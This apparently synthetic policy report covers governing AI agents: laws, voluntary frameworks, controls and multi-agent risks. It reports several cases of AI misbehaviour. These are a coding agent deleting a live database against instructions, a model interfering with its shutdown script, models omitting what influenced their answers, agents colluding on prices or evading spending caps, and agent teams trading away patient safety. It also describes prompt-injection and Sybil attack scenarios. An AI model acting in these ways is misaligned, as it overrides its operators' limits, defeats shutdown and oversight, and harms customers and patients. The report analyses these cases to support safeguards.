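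These laws address much larger harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The start-up that built the booking agent is not a frontier developer, and a three-night hotel bill of $1,350 instead of $900 is not a critical safety incident. The laws could still help a claimant indirectly. If a developer's published framework promised protections against agents escaping control, the claimant could cite it as evidence of what the developer knew and considered reasonable.

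Colorado's SB 26-189 is closer to everyday commerce because it governs consequential decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing and lending. It could apply to a landlord's agent that rejects a prospective tenant. But choosing a hotel room for someone, or refusing to refund it, is not a decision about that person's access to housing.

All four laws, like the EU's high-risk class, cover powerful models or important decisions. An ordinary faulty transaction falls outside them because an agent can lose a customer's money without involving either. Even where the laws apply, they mostly set out what companies must document, disclose or report. They do not determine whether the $450 contract is valid or whether the bank must refund the payment.

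### Binding rules for agents elsewhere

China may already have binding law written specifically for agents, so it is unsafe to claim that no country does. Hogan Lovells reported in June 2026 that China's cyberspace administration had issued "rules for intelligent agents". Chinese regulators publish binding measures, such as those of 2023 on generative AI services, but also opinions and guidelines that set policy without creating penalties. English summaries often use "rules" for both, so the word alone doesn't establish whether the new document is binding.

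South Korea and Japan have passed general AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users about generative and "high-impact" AI, and sets further duties for high-impact uses such as loan screening. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes research and use, and contains no fines. Neither law was written specifically for agents, though the Korean disclosure rule can cover agents that use generative AI.

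The United States has had binding provisions on "electronic agents" for 25 years, in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act. These provisions probably matter more to the traveller's booking than the AI Act does, but they don't cover an agent that disobeys its user.

### The "Mind the Gap" survey

Some researchers trace the problem to definitions. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven texts describe agentic AI. The texts include the EU AI Act, principles from the OECD and the G7, a US risk-management framework, and guidance from regulators or governments in Britain, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales. They compared these descriptions with their own definition, which they based on material from six companies that build agents, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

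They found four recurring errors:

- Several texts attribute human faculties, such as judgement, to software that predicts text.
- Two EU documents treat agentic AI as necessarily a group of agents, although one model with tools is enough.
- Others present autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego consider it a structural change, which happens when a developer puts a model in a loop that carries out its outputs.
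- Some guidance claims that agents learn from experience, when most of them use a fixed model and simply add stored text to its input.

They conclude from this that regulators focus on an agent's apparent reasoning and overlook the engineering decisions that control it, such as which tools it may use. They also warn that a law could require a new assessment because an agent had supposedly "learned", even though its model had not changed.

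The emphasis on permissions is well placed. A price cap in the payment tool would have stopped the $450 booking, however the law classified the model's output. The warning about learning is less convincing. The credit assistant's stored notes and the websites it uses may change while its model stays fixed, and it makes no difference to a customer refused credit because of those changes that the model's weights are the same.

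The survey's method supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. Only one of its eleven texts, the AI Act, is binding legislation. Another is an academic working paper and a third is a bank's press release, so errors in them reveal little about the law. For Singapore, the survey uses a general framework from 2020, before today's agents existed, and it omits the American statutes on electronic agents. The standard it uses to judge the texts also comes from companies with an interest in how regulators describe their products. That standard describes agents as "autonomously perceiving context, planning", the sort of language the survey criticises in others.

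A law can be effective even if its definitions are imprecise. Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act is unclear about a company that takes an open-weight model, adds a loop and connects it to a customer database. But under the Commission's transparency guidelines, a company that develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. Comparing definitions cannot answer the harder questions of what duties that provider has and whether anyone can enforce them.

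### A statute for agents or changes to existing law

Gardhouse and colleagues make a broader case for reform, arguing that the AI Act treats AI as a product that companies can assess before sale and regulators can inspect periodically. An agent's risks depend on what it does after it is sold, with tools and counterparties its developer may never have seen. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which could slow intervention when an agent and its underlying model both contribute to a problem. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, similarly find that the major AI regulations predate the deployment of AI as agents, though their firm sells audits and benefits from demand for new checks.

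A dedicated statute could put the missing duties in one place by requiring every agent that spends money to keep an action log, obey numerical limits and identify itself to other machines. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is a partial attempt at this. A single law would also be easier for a small provider to find and follow than scattered rules on contracts, payments and data.

The main objection to a separate statute for agents is that legislators would have to define an agent. If the definition depended on a language model running in a loop, a provider could replace part of the loop with a fixed script and claim to be exempt. If it depended on the absence of human approval, a meaningless click might be enough to avoid the law. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU chose a technology-neutral definition partly to avoid rewriting it whenever designs changed. A separate statute could also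 give a traveller different rights depending on whether an agent or an ordinary website had made the same mistake. Osmond and Jego criticise existing frameworks but want legislators to revise them with engineers' help rather than abandon them.

For ordinary transactions, amending consumer and payment law looks like the better course. Consumer law could require any software that spends a customer's money without the customer approving each purchase to enforce the customer's price limit, ask before making a non-refundable booking, and give the customer a copy of its log. This rule would apply because of what the software does, whether or not a court considered it an agent. Payment law could require banks to honour the same limit.

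The case for new legislation is stronger where a rule does not obviously fit into any existing law. Consumer law can define what a provider owes the traveller, but not how a hotel's system should verify an unfamiliar agent, or who should intervene when agents from a dozen companies trigger reactions in one another.

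## What the voluntary frameworks for agents ask for

Companies that build or use agents already have detailed advice on how to identify the agents, limit their spending and stop them when they misbehave. Governments and industry groups published most of it in 2026 as voluntary frameworks. The frameworks recommend largely the same controls, but few provide for anyone to check that a company has installed them. The evidence is much stronger for fixed limits on what an agent can do than for human approval of its actions.

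### Singapore's framework

The most detailed guide is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or rent them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. The announcement from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework has no penalties, and a summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes it as a best-practice guide.

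After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The new version covers risks that arise when several agents interact. It also has new advice on detecting inattentive human reviewers, choosing between fixed rules and written instructions, retesting agents after changes, and making sure staff can still do the work themselves. Companies contributed case studies of their own agents.

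The framework has four parts: limiting risk in advance, keeping humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The example below applies all four to a hotel group that wants an agent to handle refunds. The hotel group and its figures are invented.

### A refund agent under the four parts

The group, which receives 1,000 refund requests a month, would start by asking how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. IMDA's factors for severity include access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and whether an action is reversible. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and contact with untrusted material. A refund agent is risky on several of these factors because it sees guests' personal details, sends money that is hard to get back, and reads messages from strangers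 that could contain a prompt injection.

The group can then restrict what the agent is able to do. It lets the agent read bookings and the refund policy, but not the rest of the guest database. The payment tool sends money only to the card that paid for the room. Without an employee's approval, the tool also rejects any refund above $200, and all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000. IMDA prefers limits like these, which ordinary software enforces, to instructions in the agent's prompt.

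If the agent pays 600 refunds a month, averaging $80 each, it normally spends about $1,600 a day. A daily cap of $5,000, about three times the usual amount, limits what the group could lose in a day to a faulty update or a successful attack. The group would lose far more if nobody noticed for a month, so the cap is only useful alongside monitoring.

Refunds between $200 and $1,000 need an employee's approval, and the agent does not handle larger ones. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of them, including password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and Dayos does not let it handle the riskiest 10%. If the hotel group's requests divided the same way and each approval took three minutes, its staff would spend 15 hours a month on 300 approvals. Checking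 all 1,000 requests would take 50 hours, and the reviewers would probably check each one less carefully.

To keep humans accountable, the group has to decide who is responsible for what. Under IMDA's suggested division, senior managers would decide what the agent may be used for, the product team would test and monitor it, and the security team would protect it from attack. If the group rents the agent, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. If the provider refuses to share records of the agent's tool calls, the group should give the agent less access.

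IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. If reviewers reject three refunds out of 300, they may be approving the rest without reading them, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. IMDA sets no threshold, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which is true. The group could find out by adding 20 invalid requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

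Before launch, the group would test whether the agent completes the task, follows the refund policy, calls the right tools and handles errors. It might use 1,500 old requests, some with hidden instructions added. Even if the agent made no improper refunds in these tests, its true error rate could be as high as 0.2%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, comes from a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of independent tests. At 1,000 requests a month, that could mean two improper refunds, and more if real guests behave differently from the test cases.

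Because tests cannot rule out every error, IMDA recommends a gradual launch and continued monitoring. The group could begin with one hotel and have an employee approve every refund. Later, an alert would suspend the agent if it repeatedly tried to refund more than $200 or sent several refunds to the same card. If no reviewer was available, requests that needed approval would wait. The group would run new tests whenever it adopted a new version of the underlying model.

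The group should tell guests in the chat window that they are dealing with an AI agent, what it can decide, how the group uses their data and how to reach a person. Employees who work with the agent need training in its common mistakes and enough practice to process refunds by hand if it fails.

IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check everything an agent tells them. Such a request may not protect the hotel group much in a dispute, because the tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* did not expect the customer to check the chatbot's answer.

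### Stricter advice from six cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

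The six agencies group the risks under excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability. In one of their scenarios, a company's agent sorts customer-support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who takes over the component can keep using those old permissions, then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The hotel group's caps would reduce the loss from such an attack. Checking permissions again for every refund and separating the refund agent from the others might prevent it.

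Read strictly, this advice would rule out large automatic refunds and perhaps any use of guests' payment records. IMDA would let the hotel group manage the same risks with caps and approvals. The agencies' caution seems excessive for a $40 refund, since the group can decide beforehand how much it is prepared to lose. It makes sense for the operator of a power station, and the agencies were writing for critical infrastructure as well as ordinary industry.

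In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve what the agents do. A traveller who gives a booking agent a card with no spending limit would ignore both recommendations.

### Standards work in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose standards are mostly voluntary, is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and funds research on agent security and identity. The goal is agents that people can adopt with confidence and that act securely for their users, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable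 and Secure Innovation*.

The initiative began with NIST asking for evidence on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions for particular industries. Two blog posts on identity followed. In August, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) covered design principles. None of this yet gives a hotel a finished test of whether to trust an unfamiliar agent.

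In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), they include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting, and notifying the government and anyone affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" agents, although their definition requires little more than a generative model with tools for taking a range of actions.

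The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. A refund agent that found its own way around the $200 cap could qualify. One that paid false refunds because of a prompt injection would not, because an attacker had directed it. The agencies also want organisations to learn from near-misses, which for the hotel group could include an agent's failed attempt to get around the cap.

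### An industry standard that outsiders can audit

AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. Agents can be certified against it. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium that supports the standard, certification is annual and third parties test certified agents every quarter. BSI, the British standards body, says on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits a company's policies and operational controls, while adversarial tests provide separate evidence about the agent.

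A hotel group choosing a refund agent could ask providers for this certificate. It would also need to know which agent, model and tools the auditors examined, because a certificate for an agent that only answers questions would be little help in judging one that sends money.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to grant them, just as credit-rating agencies had a reason to give good ratings to the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. But AIUC also loses money if an agent it insures fails. That should make it more careful, but only if certified companies buy enough insurance for the losses to matter.

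| | Singapore's framework | Joint cybersecurity guidance | NIST's agent initiative | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | IMDA, with comments from companies | Six agencies in five countries | US standards agency | AIUC, with an industry consortium |
| Addressee | Organisations that deploy agents | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Companies and groups that write standards and protocols | Companies that want to certify an agent |
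| What it asks for | Limits, accountable people, testing, monitoring and informed users | Low-risk uses only, minimal access, layered security and human approval | Comments and participation so far | 49 controls in the January 2026 version |
| Means of checking | The organisation's own audits | The organisation's own tests, and outside reviews that it arranges | None yet | Outside audit, adversarial tests and a certificate |
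| Agents that interact | Covers conflict, collusion and miscoordination, and recommends joint testing | Covers cascading failures and compromised agents, and recommends authenticating messages | Plans research on secure interaction | Has no separate heading for it |

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues is more specialised than any of these, because its authors wrote it for systems of several agents.

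### How well the shared controls work

Singapore's framework and the joint guidance both recommend giving each agent an identity, restricting its access, having people approve important actions, recording what it does and being able to stop it.

An agent's identity is a unique credential tied to a responsible person or department. The hotel group's payment system can use it to distinguish the refund agent from the agent that answers questions about breakfast. In transactions between companies, signed payment mandates can also prove what a user permitted. IMDA warns that current identity systems usually have fixed permissions and assume a single user, while an agent may work for several people and create other agents to help it. Governments have difficulty with agent identity too. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing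 agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

A genuine credential also does not prove that an agent is behaving properly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with access to a company's contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

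There is better evidence for least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. Limiting access works even when an agent ignores or loses track of an instruction, because the agent can't delete a database it can't reach.

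Tests by Google and the Singapore government, reported by IMDA, show the limits of a list of permitted sites. The testers gave agents that operate a web browser tasks such as applying for social assistance. Some agents opened arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told them to, which such a list could have prevented. In many social-assistance tests, the agent also included personal details that the application did not need. The list would not help with that, because the agent was sending the details to the right place.

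Human approval often fails when people are asked for it too frequently. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerised drug warnings. Some of those decisions were correct because many of the warnings were irrelevant, but irrelevant warnings also teach people to stop reading. The design of warnings also affects how people respond to them. In a 2013 study of web browsers, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's.

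People who use agents also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been watching its progress instead of approving each step. Watching and interrupting works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it would work badly for refunds because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

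Better permissions can make some approvals unnecessary. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced the load on its programmers by letting coding agents run some commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. The hotel group's $200 cap similarly limits what it can lose on small refunds, so reviewers can spend their time on the 300 larger ones.

Action logs can be very long and still omit what an investigator needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that a tool may operate outside the system that monitors the agent. When several agents share a task, each may hold only part of the record. In the example of the traveller whose $300 limit was lost between two companies' agents, one company's complete log might show only that its agent never received the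 limit.

Logs of a model's stated reasoning are useful for finding faults but do not prove why it acted. In the social-assistance tests, those logs showed that the agent had sometimes considered the extra personal details relevant, which gave its developers something to correct. But a model can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment that IMDA cites, Anthropic put hints in test questions, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. A useful refund log would therefore record facts that don't depend on the model's explanation: the guest's message, the policy version, each tool call, the amount and the approver's name. The agent should also not be able to edit or delete the log.

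A shutdown control has to work without the agent's cooperation. In 2025 the research group Palisade tested OpenAI's o3 model on a set of maths problems. In 7 of 100 runs, the model interfered with a script meant to switch it off, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The hotel group could instead cancel the agent's credentials at the payment tool, which would then refuse every request. That would not recover refunds already paid, and it could leave a guest with a cancelled booking and no money. Staff would need a list of unfinished cases and a way to complete them.

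### How voluntary rules acquire legal and commercial force

A voluntary framework becomes binding on a company that promises in a contract to follow it. But IMDA often says only that organisations should "consider" a measure, and a hotel group would find it hard to prove that a provider had failed to consider something. The group would do better to require a $200 cap, logs it can read within a day, and new tests after every model update. If the provider left out the cap, the group could claim for breach of contract without having to persuade a court that a careful company would have installed one.

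Large buyers can spread such terms across a market. In June 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added guidance on agents to the government's technical standard for AI, including ways to intervene in a system or shut it down safely. It calls for federal agencies to have human oversight and auditable reasoning logs. A supplier that wants to sell to those agencies has a reason to build these features, and it will probably sell the same product to private customers.

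Insurers need comparable records of what goes wrong before they can reward good controls with lower premiums. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has proposed a common classification of failures to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Institutions would record, for instance, whether a failure came from the model, the data, a tool, access rights or human oversight, and what followed. AIUC would benefit commercially from such data, but the data would also help its competitors and anyone trying to find out which controls work.

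Frameworks can also count as evidence in a negligence case. Suppose the refund agent has access to every guest's file and an attacker uses the agent to steal the files. A guest could cite the six agencies' advice on minimal access as evidence that the hotel group was careless. The group could cite its compliance with a framework in defence, but a court could still require more, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

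Legislatures can also give a framework legal effect. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management framework for AI or a similar one. The Act mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, so the defence would rarely matter in a dispute over a refund. A legislature could include a similar defence in a consumer law for agents that spend money.

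### Whether companies follow the frameworks

Nobody has reliable figures on how many companies follow these frameworks, and developers disclose little about their safety testing. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents and asked their developers for corrections. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

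The case studies in IMDA's framework do not fill this gap. The companies supplied their own accounts, and several sell the systems they describe. Companies that volunteer for a government publication are also likely to be more careful than average.

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reply that a company may have good controls but keep the details private, perhaps for security reasons. The index also describes agents as they were in 2025, before Singapore's framework or the joint guidance existed. Voluntary guidance can also change quickly. IMDA revised its framework within four months, while the EU postponed its high-risk duties by more than a year.

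This argument supports having voluntary frameworks, but it is a poor reason to rely on them to protect customers. A guest cannot tell a hotel group that has capped its refund agent's access from one that only claims to have done so, and the careful group bears costs that its competitor avoids. Publishing spending limits, test results and incident counts would give attackers little help. Lawmakers could require companies whose agents handle customers' money to publish at least this information, and leave the detailed engineering to standards that are easier to update.

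## Multi-agent interaction and other risks that governance documents cover least

Most controls in the voluntary frameworks apply to one company's agent at a time. But a traveller's booking agent may deal with a hotel's sales agent, a reseller's pricing agent and a bank's fraud agent, and the booking can go wrong even if each agent does what its company intended. Very few AI governance documents cover such failures, and a claimant would struggle to show who was at fault.

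### What over 1,000 documents cover

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, sorted over 950 laws, standards and similar texts by the AI risks they mention. Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps the archive of documents. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest. The MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, extended the work to over 1,000 documents.

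In both rounds, the same three of the 24 risks had the least coverage: AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the 684 US federal documents in the archive dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents that set out detailed measures |
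|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems (the most covered) | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |

The study also found that only 33 of the documents mention the sector that includes hotels and restaurants, and two of those describe in any detail how to govern AI there. Finance and insurance appear in 93. A panel of 272 experts rated that sector "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, and it had the widest gap between rated vulnerability and coverage of any sector.

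These figures measure how often documents mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how well the law deals with it. The archive leaves out general law, so the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which has allowed two parties' programs to form a contract since 1999, does not count as covering multi-agent interaction. The archive includes bills that never passed, and the study gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the full collection is mostly American and federal, so it does not represent the world as a whole. Outside the United States, for example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, discusses secret collusion between agents, cascades of errors, and "agent worms" that copy themselves between applications.

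The model was also tested on only six documents before it classified a thousand. The MIT researchers found that it tended to count documents as covering a risk when they merely used the language of governance. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model had misapplied one category, "governance failure", so badly that the results for it were unusable. The initiative is still validating the method. Even if the model had missed as many multi-agent documents as it found, the federal share would be only 2.6%, so such errors probably don't change the main result. The age of the federal sample may matter more, because the sample ends six months before Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act.

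Lawmakers do not necessarily need to address every risk with a low coverage figure. For example, it is uncertain whether any current AI system has interests that a person could harm, and none of the disputes about the $450 hotel room depends on the answer. The devaluation of human effort is a more immediate problem. If a booking agent reads a travel writer's review and books a room without showing the traveller the page, the writer earns nothing from the visit. Copyright and competition law may help the writer, but the archive mostly excludes both.

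Hung and colleagues suggest that documents neglect such questions because they concern who gains and who loses, which is hard to agree on. The essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* argues, less charitably, that AI companies' own frameworks deal well with risks that threaten the companies' business but ignore risks the companies contribute to, such as market concentration and the displacement of workers. Neither explanation fits multi-agent risk very well. Hung and colleagues say it is neglected because it is new and technically difficult, and add that nobody has worked out agents' contractual obligations or who is accountable for the harm they cause.

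### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification. It divides failures in groups of agents into three types, based on the agents' goals.

- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but do not manage to work together. A traveller's flight agent and hotel agent may book different dates.
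- Conflict happens when agents have different goals and make everyone worse off by pursuing them. Two travellers' agents that both want the last room may send so many requests that the hotel's website stops responding.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that people do not want, as rival hotels' pricing agents would if they learned to keep rates high.

The classification is useful because the remedies differ. Better communication should reduce miscoordination, but it could make collusion easier. A regulator may want rival hotels' agents to exchange less information and a traveller's own agents to exchange more, so it needs to know which agents have the same goal. That is not always obvious from outside, since a booking agent that earns commission from a hotel partly shares the hotel's goal.

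### Who can act, and which failures fall to no one

In their Australian study, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute start from the premise that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. They find that who can correct each failure depends more on who governs the agents than on how the agents work or how many there are.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act | What is out of reach |
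|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A hotel group's refund agent and its fraud-checking agent | The hotel group, which can inspect, restrict or stop both | Little in principle, though the agents may act faster than staff can follow |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Hotels' agents and travellers' agents on one booking platform | Each company for its own agent, and the platform for identity checks, monitoring and shutdowns | Harm that shows only in the behaviour of all the agents together, unless the members share their data |
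| Nobody | A traveller's agent and an unknown reseller's agent on the open web | Each company for its own agent only | False identities, manipulated reputations and instability across a whole market |

When one organisation runs every agent, the main dangers are misunderstandings and errors that spread. When companies with opposed interests operate under shared rules, their agents can also come into conflict or collude. A booking platform could respond by requiring members to share monitoring data, watching for prices that move together, and suspending trade when they do. A single hotel could not do this because it sees only its own agent's side of each exchange.

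On the open web, a company can either restrict its agent so tightly that strangers can do little damage, which also makes the agent less useful, or let it deal only with other agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on registers of identities and reputations that Reid and colleagues say are not yet widely established.

Their example of a Sybil attack, in which one dishonest agent pretends to be many independent ones, shows a risk that no one is responsible for addressing. The agent might invent 40 hotels whose agents all vouch for one reseller, so that a traveller's agent trusts the reseller and pays. The provider of the traveller's agent cannot tell that the 40 identities have one owner. A register that gave each person or company one root identity could reveal this, but somebody would have to run it, keep attackers out and persuade honest companies to join.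 No company has a duty to do so, and any that tried would pay for a service that also benefited its competitors.

Companies may also overestimate how much they control. A hotel group might design its refund agent for human guests and assume that the company governs the whole system. But a guest can send an agent to ask for the refund without telling anyone. The hotel's agent would then be dealing with an agent that the hotel does not govern, and the two could conflict.

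These dangers had not fully materialised by 2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Those that did mostly used one-way handoffs, which leave little room for misunderstanding. The consultations covered only some firms, but they suggest that lawmakers have some time to prepare. The study leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the sale of a second-hand concert ticket, where neither side would have a compliance department.

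### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose a booking passes through five agents in turn, each of which does its part correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all five succeed is 90.4% (0.98^5). Almost one booking in ten goes wrong, even though every company in the chain could accurately report 98% reliability. With ten agents, the chance of success falls to 81.7%. For a chain of five to be 98% reliable, each agent would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

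If the last company compared each booking with the traveller's original request and caught 80% of the errors, the failure rate would fall from 9.6% to 1.9%. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of final check because the agents in a chain often verify only their own part of the task.

Without such a check, it would be unwise to rely on later agents to notice errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A bad plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

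An error can also grow as it passes between agents. In a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, several agents shared a set of files. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file named as if it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that somebody had lost a real list, and the whole group began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

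The usual remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents exchange a form with fixed fields instead of ordinary sentences. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a fair summary of the request, but the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have requested the missing details.

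In the $450 hotel room example, a required maximum-price field would have kept the $300 limit from being lost between two companies' agents. But requiring a field doesn't ensure that the entry is correct, so every later agent would still accept a misread date.

### When many agents share a model

The arithmetic above assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but agents built on the same model often don't. This matters when companies try to catch errors by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority's answer, as some may do. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on the same question only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so paying for two extra agents doesn't improve reliability.

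Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents that discuss a question before they vote can do worse, because models trained to be agreeable tend to adopt the majority's view. A company can reduce both problems by using different models and hiding each agent's first answer from the others.

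No company can do that for a whole market. Suppose 100,000 travellers use booking agents from 20 providers, who all rent the same underlying model. In a normal month 1% of bookings go wrong, and the providers and their insurers can plan for about 1,000 complaints. Then an update makes the model ignore price limits whenever a hotel quotes its rates in a certain format. Most of the complaints arrive in the same week, from customers of all 20 providers. A provider that had compared its agent with its competitors' would have found nothing unusual.

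In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such problems diffusion effects, because they come from the wide use of AI and nobody can predict them by examining a single model. Much AI regulation, including the American state laws on frontier models, relies on developers to test a model before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that governments should add rules for the companies and systems that use the model, and for dealings between agents. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if some duties moved from model developers to others. But they also want to keep the rules on models. The hotel example supports having both, since the developer's testing might find a fault in the update but would not reveal that 20 providers depended on it.

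### How teams of agents neglect safety

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to somebody else. They call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens among AI agents that work for one organisation and share a goal.

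In their main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers judged the program on another 100, 28 of them with sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, a discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

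Nobody could meet both goals. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $108,000, or $1,080 for each of the 100 patients, before counting any discharges. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent's choice with that of a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

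| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught when a team replaced a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | About 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | About 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

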